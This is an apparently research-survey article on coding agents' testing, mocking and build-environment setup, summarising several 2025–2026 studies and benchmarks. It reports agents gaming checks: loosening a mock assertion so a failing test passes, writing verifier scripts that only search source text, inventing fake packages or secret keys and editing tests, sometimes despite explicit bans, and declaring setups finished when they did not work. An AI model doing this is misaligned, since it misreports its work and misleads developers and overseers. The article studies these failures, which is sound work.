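In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic change by telling agents not to run tests or project scripts at all. They also left each project's dependencies uninstalled, so most attempts to disobey would fail. In other runs, agents had a small budget for running code, a reminder of its cost, or no limit. The study tested three agents in five settings on 200 issues, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the related SWE-bench Lite, for a total of 3,000 runs.

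Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 63 of the 100 Lite issues without running code and 64 with no limit on running it. On Verified, it solved 64 without running code and 67 with no limit. Codex, using GPT-5.2, solved 74 without running code and 73 with no limit on Lite, and 73 and 75 on Verified. Banning code execution lowered the solve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points across these four comparisons, which was not statistically significant. For Claude Code, it also cut token use by 56 to 62% and roughly halved the time.

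Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue and got a usable result from about half of those attempts. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified runs with the commands blocked, and Claude Code solved 63 issues instead of 67. With only 100 issues in each comparison, a real loss of a few points would be hard to detect. Only one of the six comparisons, two of which used a much weaker open model, met the researchers' formal standard for showing that any difference was smaller than five points.

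The paper's analysis of the failures suggests that running code helped so little because most of the wrong fixes passed at least one check that the agent had chosen. Among the cases where agents failed both with and without the ban, 81% of Claude Code's and all of Codex's included at least one passing run of the agent's own tests. The percentages are approximate because the paper's tables give different counts of these cases. An agent may also have passed a test early and stopped on a different result.

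The two commercial agents also made only one edit in 54 to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run code. In many of these cases, they either found the right fix by reading the code or made a wrong one and never discovered the error.

Both studies used well-known Python projects, and the models may have seen the projects, or even the fixes, in training. Lin and colleagues checked for simple recall by comparing the fixes written with and without the ban. They found that 24% of Claude Code's fixes and 1% of Codex's were identical, which suggests the models weren't mostly copying word for word, but they may still have known the code well enough to manage without running it. Neither study measures what happens when an agent builds new software for a company, where it can't rely on such familiarity and may have to set up the kind of environment that SWE-bench provides.

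### Changing how the agent writes its tests

The content of the tests may matter more than their number. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, an agent program that makes the model reason through the code without running it at several stages. Before writing a test, the model has to work out which inputs to use and what the output should be. On issues from SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, the MiniMax-M3 model solved 68% with this step and 61% when the researchers removed only this step. The agent wrote and ran tests in both versions. Changing how it worked out the expected results therefore made a larger difference than any seen in Chen and colleagues' totals, although the benchmark and model were different.

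Test-driven development is an older technique for keeping the expected result independent of the code. Programmers write a test first, watch it fail, and then write just enough code to make it pass. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article by a practitioner at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small trial of the technique with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks of three sizes. Another model judged the solutions without being told which method had produced them. Its rankings showed no clear advantage for test-driven development, and more often placed the ordinary solutions slightly higher. The test-driven runs used at least three times as many tokens, though that count includes repeated text that takes little compute to process.

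Tests written before the code still contained mistakes. One test-driven program added a headcount to a dollar total, and one of its tests required the wrong total. Some tests computed the "expected" answer by running the program's own code, so they could hardly fail. The trial had only a handful of solutions per task, too few to show whether writing tests first makes these errors rarer.

### Whether agents start a check, and what they do with the result

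Ma and colleagues argue that their agents lacked "validation self-awareness", by which they mean choosing a check that suits the product and running it without being asked. Agents differ a great deal in how often they run a check without being asked. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded how often agents ran their program's demo script from start to finish before they stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini Flash in none. Running a demo would catch a program that compiles and then crashes, but it wouldn't reveal an unused library.

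Agents can also do the wrong thing when a clear result is available. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this 65.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 60.5%. When the project included a correct test for the reported bug, which the existing code passed, the rates rose only to 72.7% and 70.0%. Both agents still changed the code in more than a quarter of cases, though the test would have shown that it was already right.

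The state of the environment affected whether agents looked for such evidence. Agents given an ordinary bug report tried to reproduce the bug before editing the code much less often when the researchers removed the project's change history and did not set up the environment.

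## Mocks and stubs written by agents

An agent that tests a signup service with a stubbed mail sender often saves the stub in the project, next to the tests that use it. Researchers can therefore count agents' mocks and stubs in public projects, which they can't do for checks that an agent runs once at the command line and doesn't save.

### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes searched for mocks in 1,254,878 commits made in 2025 to 2,168 active GitHub projects. The projects were written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and each contained a settings file or folder for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor.

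The researchers found the agents' commits by searching the author and co-author fields for the names of these three agents and others, such as Devin and Aider. The search found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 projects, and a manual check of 500 found no mistakes. They identified tests by file and folder names, and mocks by new names in the test code that contained words such as "mock", "stub", "fake" or "spy". In a manual check of 100 commits labelled as adding mocks, 94 were labelled correctly.

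| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Add or change tests | 23% (11,035 of 48,563) | 13% (158,326 of 1,206,315) |
| Add a mock, as a share of the commits that add or change tests | 36% (3,934 of 11,035) | 26% (40,966 of 158,326) |

Agents may add more mocks because they work on projects that need more of them, such as those that depend on many outside services. To account for this, Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors within the same project. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, a small effect by their statistical measure. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. The typical project in this second group had only five agent commits that touched tests, so its percentage is very rough.

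Two features of the method could distort the comparison, in opposite directions. Developers can commit an agent's work under their own names, and the study then counts it as theirs, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. This probably happened, because 949 of the projects had agent settings but no commit that credited an agent. The study also counts a commit as adding mocks whether it adds one or fifty. If agents make larger commits than people do, their commits would contain mocks more often for that reason alone.

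The study also compared the words used in mocks' names. Of 496 projects where agents had added mocks, people had used "fake" in 57% and agents in 32%. The gap may mean that agents are less inclined to build fakes in Fowler's stricter sense, which have to work. But people also made far more commits, which gave them more chances to use each word at least once.

An agent may mock often because the project's rules require it. The home automation project Home Assistant tells agents to mock external services, and 61 of the 87 agent commits that touched its tests added mocks. The browser-use project tells agents not to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, and two of them seemed to break the rule. Most projects leave the choice to the agent. Of about 112,000 instruction files for Claude on GitHub in October 2025, about 102,000 contained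 the word "test" and only 13,000 contained the word "mock".

Commit records can show that an agent replaced a payment service with a mock, for example, but not whether the mock behaved like the real service, whether the agent could have used the real service, or whether it relied on that test before it finished. Hora and Robbes cite a complaint by Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, that a model sometimes chooses a mock "even though the actual object is fine". Their counts don't show how common this is.

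### A payment test that needs a mock

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a mock catches a fault that an ordinary check misses. A program sends a bank a request to authorise a card payment of 150 and tries again if the request times out.

The test replaces the program's connection to the bank with a mock object. A stub scripts this object to time out on the first request and approve the second. An output assertion then checks the program's result, and a mock assertion checks how the program used the mock, in this case that it made exactly two requests for the right card and amount.

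Suppose a stub for a bank is scripted to time out on the first payment request and approve the second. A correct program stops after the approval, but one with a faulty retry loop sends a third request. Mockito, a common Java mocking library, repeats a stub's last response when the script runs out, so the stub approves the third request too. The faulty program returns the same result as the correct one, and the output assertion passes. The error is visible only in the number of requests, which is three instead of two. A real bank might have charged the customer twice.

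Mocks are useful because a tester can't easily make a real bank time out on demand, while a mock can do it every time the test runs. The mock also records every request, so the test can catch an extra request that checking only the final result would miss. The test doesn't depend on a network or the bank's software, so a failure points to the program or the test. Such tests are also fast, as Meszaros's team found when it replaced its database for testing.

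Like the mock with the invented "send_bulk" function, the stub reflects its author's beliefs about the real service, which may be wrong. If the bank's connection signals a time-out with a different error from the stub's, the retry code works in the test but never runs in production. One remedy is a contract test, which runs the same checks against the stub and the real service.

Mock assertions can also be too strict. The documentation for Sinon.JS, a JavaScript mocking library, warns that mocks with built-in expectations "enforce implementation details", so a test may fail after a harmless rewrite of the code. It recommends a plain stub for any call that the programmer wouldn't otherwise write an assertion about, and generally no more than one mock per test. A test should check how many payment requests a program sends, because an extra one can cost a customer money, but it usually doesn't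 need to check how many times the program reads a setting from memory.

### How MockBench compares mocks

Ning and colleagues built MockBench to measure how well models and agents write mocks. It has 165 tasks based on real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, the researchers took a working set of tests, removed the mock objects, stubs and mock assertions, and asked a model or agent to write replacements. They left the output assertions in place, and the code under test was correct.

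Six models each wrote an answer without running anything. Three agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) could read the project, run the tests and revise their work for up to five minutes. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the six models, so comparing them with that model alone shows what the agent loop adds.

To simulate a case where the real service is unavailable, the researchers removed the dependencies' code from the agents' workspace and disconnected the network. The agents had to infer how a dependency behaves from the code that calls it.

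One measure, executability, is the share of tests that compile and pass. Another, fidelity, compares the new mocks with the originals. For each stub, the researchers recorded the object, method, inputs, kind of response and value returned. If any of these differed from the original, the whole stub counted as a mismatch. They ignored differences in variable names and treated equivalent commands as the same.

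Fidelity is reported as an F1 score, which combines two percentages. Precision (*P*) is the share of the new stubs that match the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference stubs that the new version reproduced. The formula is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference has four stubs and an agent writes five, three of which match, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67%. The researchers scored mock objects and mock assertions the same way.

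The last measure is the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests catch. The faults are errors in how the program uses its dependencies, such as a repeated or missing call.

### More tests pass, but the mocks are no closer to the reference

Running the tests helped a great deal on Java. DeepSeek alone produced passing tests 44.1% of the time, compared with 71% to 89% for the agents. Java code with a wrong type or a missing import doesn't compile, and an agent can read the error and correct it. On Python, DeepSeek alone already produced passing tests 86.5% of the time. Only mini-SWE-agent did better, at 96%, while Claude Code reached 79% and OpenCode 83%.

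Most of the agents' remaining failures came from running out of time. When an agent delivered something, its tests almost always passed, partly because the researchers saved an agent's work only once it had passed every test.

Fidelity did not improve in the same way. On Python it was much lower for the agents than for the same model working alone.

| F1 on Python | Mock objects | Stubs | Mock assertions |
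|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 84% | 68% | 72% |
| DeepSeek alone | about 86% | about 64% | about 73% |
| Average of the three agents, all using DeepSeek | 82% | 49% | 45% |

The agents scored about 15 points lower than DeepSeek on stubs and 28 points lower on mock assertions. Comparing them with the six-model average would slightly overstate their disadvantage on stubs, because DeepSeek scored below that average.

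The Java results were more mixed. The agents averaged 69% on stubs, compared with 62% for the six models, but both groups averaged 62% on mock assertions. DeepSeek alone scored 70% on mock assertions, higher than any of the three agents.

Agents had the most trouble getting a stub's return value right. On Python, their stubs scored 69% for naming the right object and method, but only 49% when the return value also had to match. A model can see in the code which method the program calls, but the value depends on the situation the test's author had in mind, and an error message rarely reveals it.

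In an example from TqSdk, a financial software library, the reference stub returned a realistic series of numbers with some values missing, while an agent's stub returned a series of ones. The output assertion compared only the lengths of the result and the input, so the test passed with either series. A program that mishandled missing values might also have passed with the agent's stub, because its series had none.

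Giving the agents ten minutes instead of five raised their average pass rate from 81% to 92% on Java and from 86% to 91% on Python. Fidelity stayed about the same or fell. On Java, for example, the stubs' average score fell from 69% to 62%. These results don't support the idea that a longer loop would close the gap. They also don't show that extra time makes mocks worse, since the tasks that agents finished only with more time were probably harder.

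### How an agent repairs a test by weakening it

In a task taken from the monitoring software Zipkin, the reference test requires the program to request the database's version exactly twice. Claude Code first wrote a mock assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to accept one or more calls. The test passed, but it could no longer detect a third or fourth call.

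Mockito normally reports the actual number of calls when such an assertion fails, so the agent probably had the number it needed. Copying that number would have restored the original check here because the program was correct. But it would be a poor general policy. In the payment example, it would change the expected count from two to three, and the test would then require the extra request. The right number has to come from the payment rules, in line with the earlier point about test oracles.

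In a separate Java experiment, Ning and colleagues removed only the stubs and kept the reference mock objects and mock assertions, so the agents had no assertions to weaken. All three agents passed every test, while DeepSeek without an agent passed 61%. The values returned by the agents' stubs were also slightly closer to the reference, with F1 scores of 50% to 64% compared with 48% for DeepSeek alone. So running the tests can improve stubs, at least when the agent does not write the assertions. Many of the returned values still differed from the reference even though every test passed.

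### Which faults the new tests miss

Ning and colleagues tested whether these differences matter by introducing faults into the correct programs, a technique known as mutation testing. They repeated or removed a call, changed a call's input, added a forbidden call or swapped two calls. They kept only the faults that passed every output assertion but that the reference's mock assertions caught. The table gives the share of these faults that the new tests also caught, counting only tasks where the new tests had passed on the correct program.

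| | Java: tasks passed | Java: faults caught | Python: tasks passed | Python: faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 44% | 69% | 83% | 98% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 71% | 80% | 90% |
| OpenCode | 83% | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 89% | 64% | 96% | 70% |

On Python, DeepSeek on its own caught almost all the faults, while the agents missed between 10% and 30% of them. Of the three agents, mini-SWE-agent passed the most tasks and caught the fewest faults, but with so few agents that could be a coincidence.

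The agents still do better than DeepSeek alone on Java if failed tasks count too. If a test that fails on correct code is useless and the faults are spread evenly over the tasks, multiplying the two Java columns gives the share of all faults that usable tests would catch. That share is about 30% for DeepSeek alone and 50% to 57% for the agents. For Python, it is about 81% for DeepSeek alone and 67% to 71% for the agents. An agent's loop therefore helps where the model struggles to write code that compiles, even though each passing test is no better at finding faults. The loop seems to do harm where the model already writes working tests.

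The choice of model also matters. Without an agent, GPT-5.5 caught 91% of the faults on Java and 96% on Python. All the agents used DeepSeek, so MockBench doesn't show whether an agent running GPT-5.5 would lose as much.

In one test from the database library MyBatis, the reference version checks that the program calls one method to fetch a value and never calls a second method, "wasNull". The new version checks only the first call. Both versions pass on the correct program and fail when it fetches the value twice. When the researchers added a call to "wasNull", the reference version failed but the new version missed the fault.

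### Ten kinds of error

Ning and colleagues examined 660 outputs from DeepSeek and the three agents and sorted the errors into ten types. All ten types can occur in a test that passes.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing mock | The test leaves a real helper function running that the reference replaced |
| Real object instead of a mock | The test creates a real configuration object |
| Missing stub | The test scripts two of a dependency's responses and omits a third |
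| Inputs no longer distinguished | The stub answers "yes" to every input, although the reference answers "yes" to only one combination |
| Wrong response | The stub returns a series of ones instead of realistic numbers |
| Missing mock assertion | The test no longer checks that the program requested a job's status |
| Inputs not checked | The test checks that a call happened once, but not that it had no inputs |
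| Number of calls not checked | The test checks the latest call's inputs, but not that it was the only call |
| Order not checked | The test accepts two commands in either order |
| Waiting not checked | The test checks that a background operation was called, but not that the program waited for it |

The stub that always returns "yes" comes from Apollo, a system that distributes settings to many computers. An operator can try new settings on selected computers before sending them to the rest, so the real service should report a trial only for the selected ones. The agent's stub reports a trial for every computer, so the test would pass even if the program checked the wrong one.

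On its own, DeepSeek made errors most often in stubs, in about 70% of its flawed outputs. The agents made errors most often in mock assertions, in 67% of their flawed outputs on Java and 82% on Python. In many of these, the assertion was missing. This fits the Zipkin case, since deleting or loosening an assertion is an easy way to get a failing test to pass. However, the comparison rests on few cases. DeepSeek's Java percentages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from only about seven flawed outputs.

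### When a different mock is still a good one

Some of the differences that MockBench counts as errors may be reasonable choices. In another Apollo task, DeepSeek created a real configuration object where the reference used a mock. Ning and colleagues count this as a failure because the test can no longer check how the program used the object. But the real object behaves as it will in production, and Beck's complaint is about agents that use a mock when the real object would work. The agent that left a helper function running may also have made a reasonable choice. Its test is more fragile because it depends on more code, but it also exercises more of the real program.

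The reference tests also reflect the researchers' views about what to check, because the researchers wrote the Python tests and added mocks and assertions to the existing Java ones. A programmer who followed the advice from Sinon.JS might deliberately leave out several of those assertions, which would lower their F1 score. The fault measure has a similar bias. Because the researchers kept only faults that the reference tests catch, those tests automatically score 100%, and a new test gets no credit for catching a fault they miss.

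It is hard to explain all of the agents' results this way, though. On Python, DeepSeek without an agent was compared with the same references and matched them much more often, and its tests caught more of the faults. The agents ran on the same model and had more information, but they often used that information to remove a check.

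## Environments built by agents, and whether the software runs elsewhere

An agent that writes a mock replaces one dependency of a project that usually already runs. Agents also set up whole build environments, and some write the verifier script that checks whether the setup worked. Researchers want many such environments because they can only train or test a coding agent on a project that runs, and setting up each environment by hand is slow.

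### An environment and its verifier script

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team had agents build 807,693 environments from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project on GitHub. The team kept only pull requests that changed the tests as well as the code. A language model split each one into a test patch, containing the changes to the tests, and a fix patch, containing the repair. A building agent then went through these steps:

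1. It applied the test patch to the code that still had the bug.
2. It installed what the project needed and wrote evaluation.sh, a verifier script that returns zero for a pass and any other number for a fail. The script could run the developers' tests or new tests that the agent wrote.
3. It tried the script on both versions of the code, using one command to apply the fix patch and another to remove it.
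4. When it submitted the script, the system ran it on both versions. The script had to fail on the buggy code and succeed on the fixed code.
5. A detector, which is also a language model, read the script and rejected it if it only searched the source text.

After a rejection, the agent tried again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On pull requests held back for testing, this repeated validation raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

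The detector is necessary because a script can tell the two versions apart by their text, without running either. Suppose a developer fixes the signup service's handling of capitalised addresses by adding a call to "lower()", which converts them to lower case. A script that searches the file for "lower()" fails on the old code and passes on the new. It would do the same on a machine with no Python and no database, so its success is no evidence that the environment works. It would also reject a correct repair that ignores capitals in some other way, and accept one that mentions "lower()" only in a comment.

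The team measured how often this happens on 320 pull requests, split evenly among eight groups of programming languages. The table shows the five most successful models.

| Model | Successful builds | Successful builds if text searches count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 78.4% | 82.5% | 4.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 7.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.6% | 85.6% | 10.0 points |
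| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.7% | 72.5% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 71.6% | 4.7 points |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference is 32 scripts, about 12% of those that passed the two-version test. Counting them would move the model from third place to first.

The team trained its own builder, Qwen-Next-80A3, on recorded building attempts, keeping only those that succeeded without a text search. It credits this filter for the model's small difference. The filter may well have helped, but Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller difference without it, and the comparison doesn't include the Qwen model before this training.

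### What the detector lets through

The detector checks only whether the script runs the code. In one case the team presents as acceptable, an agent was working on a bug in glyphsLib, a Python library for font files. It built mock objects, ran the buggy code and checked that no exception occurred. A fix that stopped the crash but returned a wrong value would probably pass this script, and the mocks may not behave like the real font objects.

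The two-version test also includes only one wrong version, the original code. A coding agent later graded by the script will submit other wrong versions, and the procedure does not measure how many of those the script would catch.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that some task descriptions were ambiguous, some containers did not fully match the stated requirements, and some tests did not fit the task. They built another agent to judge quality, which was right on 78.7% of human-labelled examples. In the production run, the same Qwen model wrote the scripts and served as the judge, so it may have missed the kinds of weakness it tended to produce.

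The scripts still seem useful in bulk. The team had agents attempt the tasks, kept 500,000 attempts that passed the verifier script and a further quality filter, and trained a Qwen model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61%. That benchmark uses tests from the original projects, so the gain can't come from satisfying agent-written scripts. But training can work even when many scripts are faulty, while a developer who relies on one environment needs that one to be right.

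### What counts as a successful set-up

Most studies of set-up agents use a looser standard than SWE-Universe. EnvBench scans imports in Python projects and checks that Java and Kotlin projects compile. These checks are quick enough to cover nearly a thousand projects, but Eliseeva and colleagues acknowledge that neither finds problems that appear only when the program runs.

Repo2Run, an agent that sets up Python projects, goes slightly further. It accepts a set-up once the test program can load the project's tests, whether or not they pass (Matter, 2026, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*). *EnvPilot* (2026) requires the tests to run to the end but allows them to fail. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-version test like SWE-Universe's. A set-up could meet any of these standards even if the program does not work.

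| Standard | How a broken set-up could meet it |
|---|---|
| A scan finds every imported package | Empty files with the right names would satisfy the scan |
| The code compiles | The program compiles, then stops at start-up because a setting or a database is missing |
| The test program loads the tests | The tests load but would all fail if they ran |
| The tests run to the end, with failures allowed | Tests fail because the environment is wrong, and the judge blames the code |
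| A script fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code | The script searches the text |

The standard in *EnvPilot* has a sensible purpose, since many projects have faulty tests that no set-up agent could be expected to repair. *EnvPilot* tells the judging model to count a missing package as an environment fault and a wrong result as a fault in the code. But the environment can also cause wrong results. For example, code that relies on the number 1 and the text "1" being equal gives wrong results when it runs on SQLite.

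### How far the standards disagree

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the quick checks with a more thorough one on 100 Python projects from EnvBench. After a tool finished setting up a project, one agent looked for faults in the container by trying to import the main packages, starting programs described in the project's instructions, and running the tests. A second agent then ran one or two commands to confirm or dismiss each suspected fault.

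EnvBench's set-up tool passed the import scan on 90% of the projects, but only 38% passed when the checking agents tested whether the packages could be imported. Three specialised set-up tools had success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher when judged by their own signs of success, such as a container that built or an installation command that finished without an error, than when judged by the checking agents.

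That verdict is an imperfect reference. The checking agents ran on the same language model as the set-up tools, and their error rate is unknown. The researchers also designed the procedure that ranked their own tool first, at 92%. Still, whether a package imports is easy to test, and occasional misjudgements are unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points.

Agents also pass the import scan much more often than they used to. In 2025, the best agent that Eliseeva and colleagues tested, running GPT-4o, passed it on 6.7% of 329 Python projects and passed the compile check on 29.5% of 665 Java and Kotlin projects. The 90% in 2026 comes from a selected sample and a newer model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a high score on this scan is now weak evidence that the environment works.

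### Submissions that fail the builder's own test

*Multi-Docker-Eval* shows how often agents submit an environment that doesn't do what it should. Each agent received a project, a description of a problem and the correct fix, and had to produce a container and a test script, though it could finish without submitting anything. The 334 problems came from 40 projects in nine programming languages.

Claude Sonnet 4 made a submission for 47.4% of the problems and passed the two-version test on 35.5%, so about a quarter of its submissions were wrong. It had the correct fix and could have tried its script on both versions before submitting. Averaged over ten models, agents made submissions for 45.9% of the problems and passed on 30.6%. These results came from a framework in which four agents shared the work and repaired errors. With RepoLaunch, a single-agent framework, the averages were 22.4% and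 8.9%, so about six in ten submissions were wrong.

In the four-agent framework, the container failed to build in 36% of attempts, and another 18% produced no usable test script. In 12.7%, the agent submitted a script that passed on the unfixed code, a false green that running the script once on that code would have exposed. Only 2.6% failed after submission because a dependency was missing.

The true success rate may be lower than the reported one. The test in *Multi-Docker-Eval* doesn't depend on how a script tells the two versions apart, so it would accept a script that only searches for text. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote such scripts in the SWE-Universe comparison. The models are now old, and newer ones probably submit fewer broken environments.

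### Running the experiment the software was written for

In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They gave agents 51 published research papers, the code for each and a fresh virtual machine, and asked them to get the software working. A hidden verifier then ran a shortened version of an experiment from the paper, so importing the package or running a toy example would not be enough. For AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models, the verifier trained a model on 64 examples for three steps and checked for a file that only the method's central component produces.

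GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of five models, on 7.8%. The researchers had already set up all 51 tasks themselves, so every task was possible. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent wrongly decided it was finished. Its last checks in these cases often tested something different from the paper's experiment, or easier.

The instructions may have contributed to this, because they included a step to "run a simple test" before finishing. An agent that imported the package and stopped had arguably followed them. Time limits of 10 to 60 minutes per task also left little time for long checks, although they don't explain why an agent would choose to stop early.

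### Inventing a package that can't be installed

In a project report from Uppsala University, Matter tested what agents do when a correct set-up is impossible. One test project needed a package from a company server that the agent could not reach. The other needed a package from a vendor's server, which required a certificate file that the agent did not have. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests.

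With the model Qwen3.5-Plus, Repo2Run and SetupX each ended with passing tests in 15 of 16 runs. In early runs that Matter examined, the agents tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a local substitute with the same name. Both tools usually reported success. A simpler agent that Matter built did the same in all 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and all 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

A fake package like this can meet most of the standards described above. The scan finds it, the import works, and the tests load, run and pass. SetupX's more thorough checks didn't reliably catch it either.

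When Matter removed a component from three real projects, SetupX found the right one in public sources each time instead of inventing a replacement. A fourth project needed a secret key that was not available; SetupX made one up and changed the test to expect the matching signature.

When SetupX's prompt forbade substitutes, 15 of 24 runs still produced a fake package, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. Some agents quoted the rule and then described the fake package as "expected environment setup". Agents given a tool for reporting problems, but no explicit rule, never used the tool, so it had no effect.

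Combining the two worked much better in Matter's own agent. With an explicit ban, a reporting tool and an instruction to use it, fakes fell to 2 of 16 runs for Qwen3.5-Plus and none for GPT-5.6 Luna. When a report also ended the run and the ban was in the main prompt, neither model produced any fakes. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still ended with passing tests after Matter added a ban and a reporting tool. None did once Matter also replaced the tool's prompt and removed a reminder, given after every step, to make the tests pass.

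These results come from two artificial projects and only a few models. Matter also counted every passing run as cheating, even if the agent disclosed the substitute in its final message, so the figures show how readily agents build a fake but not how often they conceal it. A disclosed substitute can be useful to a developer who has the real package and only wants to know whether the rest of the project runs.

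### How leftover packages hide a missing declaration

Even an agent with access to every real package can produce a project that works only on its own machine. Suppose the signup agent checks email addresses with a package called email-validator. It installs the package from the command line, and the tests pass, but it doesn't add the package to requirements.txt, the file that lists what a Python project needs. Later test runs also pass because the package is still in the agent's container. When a colleague installs everything on the list and starts the program, the program stops with the error "No module named 'email_validator'".

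Other leftovers have the same effect. A library may have come with the agent's machine, or an earlier build may have left behind a file that the current code no longer creates. Sometimes a listed package happens to install an unlisted one that the program needs, and the program works until a new version of the listed package no longer installs it.

The remedy is to rebuild from scratch. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build projects, tells them to delete the results of earlier builds and rebuild before the final check, because the evaluation container "starts clean". *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a set-up only after replaying it in a fresh container.

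SWE-Universe instead saves the agent's whole container, so anyone who uses that container also gets the leftover packages. But the project's own package list stays incomplete, and a developer who installs from it will get the error.

### Three hundred projects on a clean machine

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated projects run with only the dependencies they list. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini 100 prompts each, for projects ranging from web scrapers to business applications with databases. In every prompt, they asked for a complete list of dependencies and a project that would be "100% reproducible" in a clean environment.

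The researchers copied each project to an Ubuntu machine, installed its declared dependencies and tried to run it. They reset the machine between projects so that nothing left over from one could help the next run. A project counted as a success only if it ran without changes.

| | Claude Code | Gemini | Codex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 107 of 120 (89.2%) |
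| JavaScript | 21 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 65 of 105 (61.9%) |
| Java | 20 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 33 of 75 (44.0%) |
| All | 73 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 205 of 300 (68.3%) |

Python projects usually list their packages in a plain text file, while Java projects use a more complicated format with several kinds of dependency. This may explain part of the difference between languages, but it doesn't explain why Claude Code did so much better than the others on Java.

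Only 10 of the 95 unsuccessful projects failed because of a missing dependency declaration, although the paper's title and framing emphasise dependencies. Another 50 had faulty code, such as uninitialised variables or wrong file paths. Of the rest, 16 were too malformed to run, 4 had conflicts with the system, and 15 had other problems, such as packages that needed incompatible versions of a third. The 68.3% success rate therefore mainly measures whether generated projects start, and missing declarations caused about 3% of all projects to fail.

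The study doesn't show how many of these failures were false greens, because it didn't record whether the projects had first run on the agents' own machines. A program with a wrong file path may have worked on the agent's machine, or the agent may never have run it. The clean machine could also have hidden a few missing dependency declarations, since it came with 20 added packages, including the researchers' measuring software.

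### Declared packages and installed packages

Vangala and colleagues also report that, on average, projects used 13.5 times as many packages as they declared. One machine learning project listed three packages and loaded 52. Most of the extra packages are transitive dependencies, packages that a project's own dependencies need. Installation programs add these automatically, so a short list can be adequate.

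The size of the multiplier is also uncertain, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. One has 2.5 for Python, 1.0 for JavaScript and 9.5 for Java, and the other has 12.3, 9.7 and 18.4. The paper also reports the number of projects with an incomplete list both as 13 and as 13% of projects, which would be 39. The breakdown by agent and language adds up to 13.

### Declared, installed and loaded

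Vangala and Malik (2026) measured this more carefully in a follow-up study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 tasks each in four languages, 600 projects in total, and ran each project in a clean container. If a project failed, they gave the agent the error message and let it try again, up to ten times.

They then compared three lists of packages:

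- the declared packages, which the agent listed in its first attempt;
- the installed packages, which the container held after the last attempt;
- the loaded packages, which the program opened while it ran.

The researchers found the loaded packages by recording every file that the running program opened. If a project declares only pandas, a Python package for tables of data, the installer adds five more packages that pandas needs, so the declared list has one entry and the installed list has six.

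A "phantom" dependency is a package that is declared but never loaded, and a "hidden" dependency is one that is loaded but was not declared. About 5% of declared packages were phantoms in Python and Java, compared with about 49% in JavaScript, where about 62% of loaded packages were hidden.

Leaving a package off the list rarely stops a program from running, because most omitted packages are transitive dependencies, which the installer adds anyway. In Python, the package that agents omitted most often was `six`, a small compatibility package that many others require. But the prompt had asked for transitive dependencies too, with exact version numbers, so the agents had not followed their instructions. A company that checks the list for packages with known security faults would also miss the omitted ones, even though the program runs their code.

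The method works poorly for C++. Many C++ libraries are built into the program when it is compiled, so there is no separate file to record. Vangala and Malik acknowledge that this mostly explains the paper's very low accuracy scores for C++.

### First attempts and repairs

The share of projects that ran at the first attempt varied widely by agent and language. Claude Code succeeded on 96% of the JavaScript tasks and 86% of the Python tasks, but only 36% of the C++ tasks and 18% of the Java tasks. Gemini did better on C++ (80%) than on Python (32%).

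The C++ failures are the clearest sign that agents write code for a machine with more software installed than the one it runs on. Of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts, 28 failed because the project needed a system library that the container did not have, such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption. The same was true of 5 of Codex's 28 failures and none of Gemini's 10. After receiving the error messages, the agents repaired all 33 of these projects.

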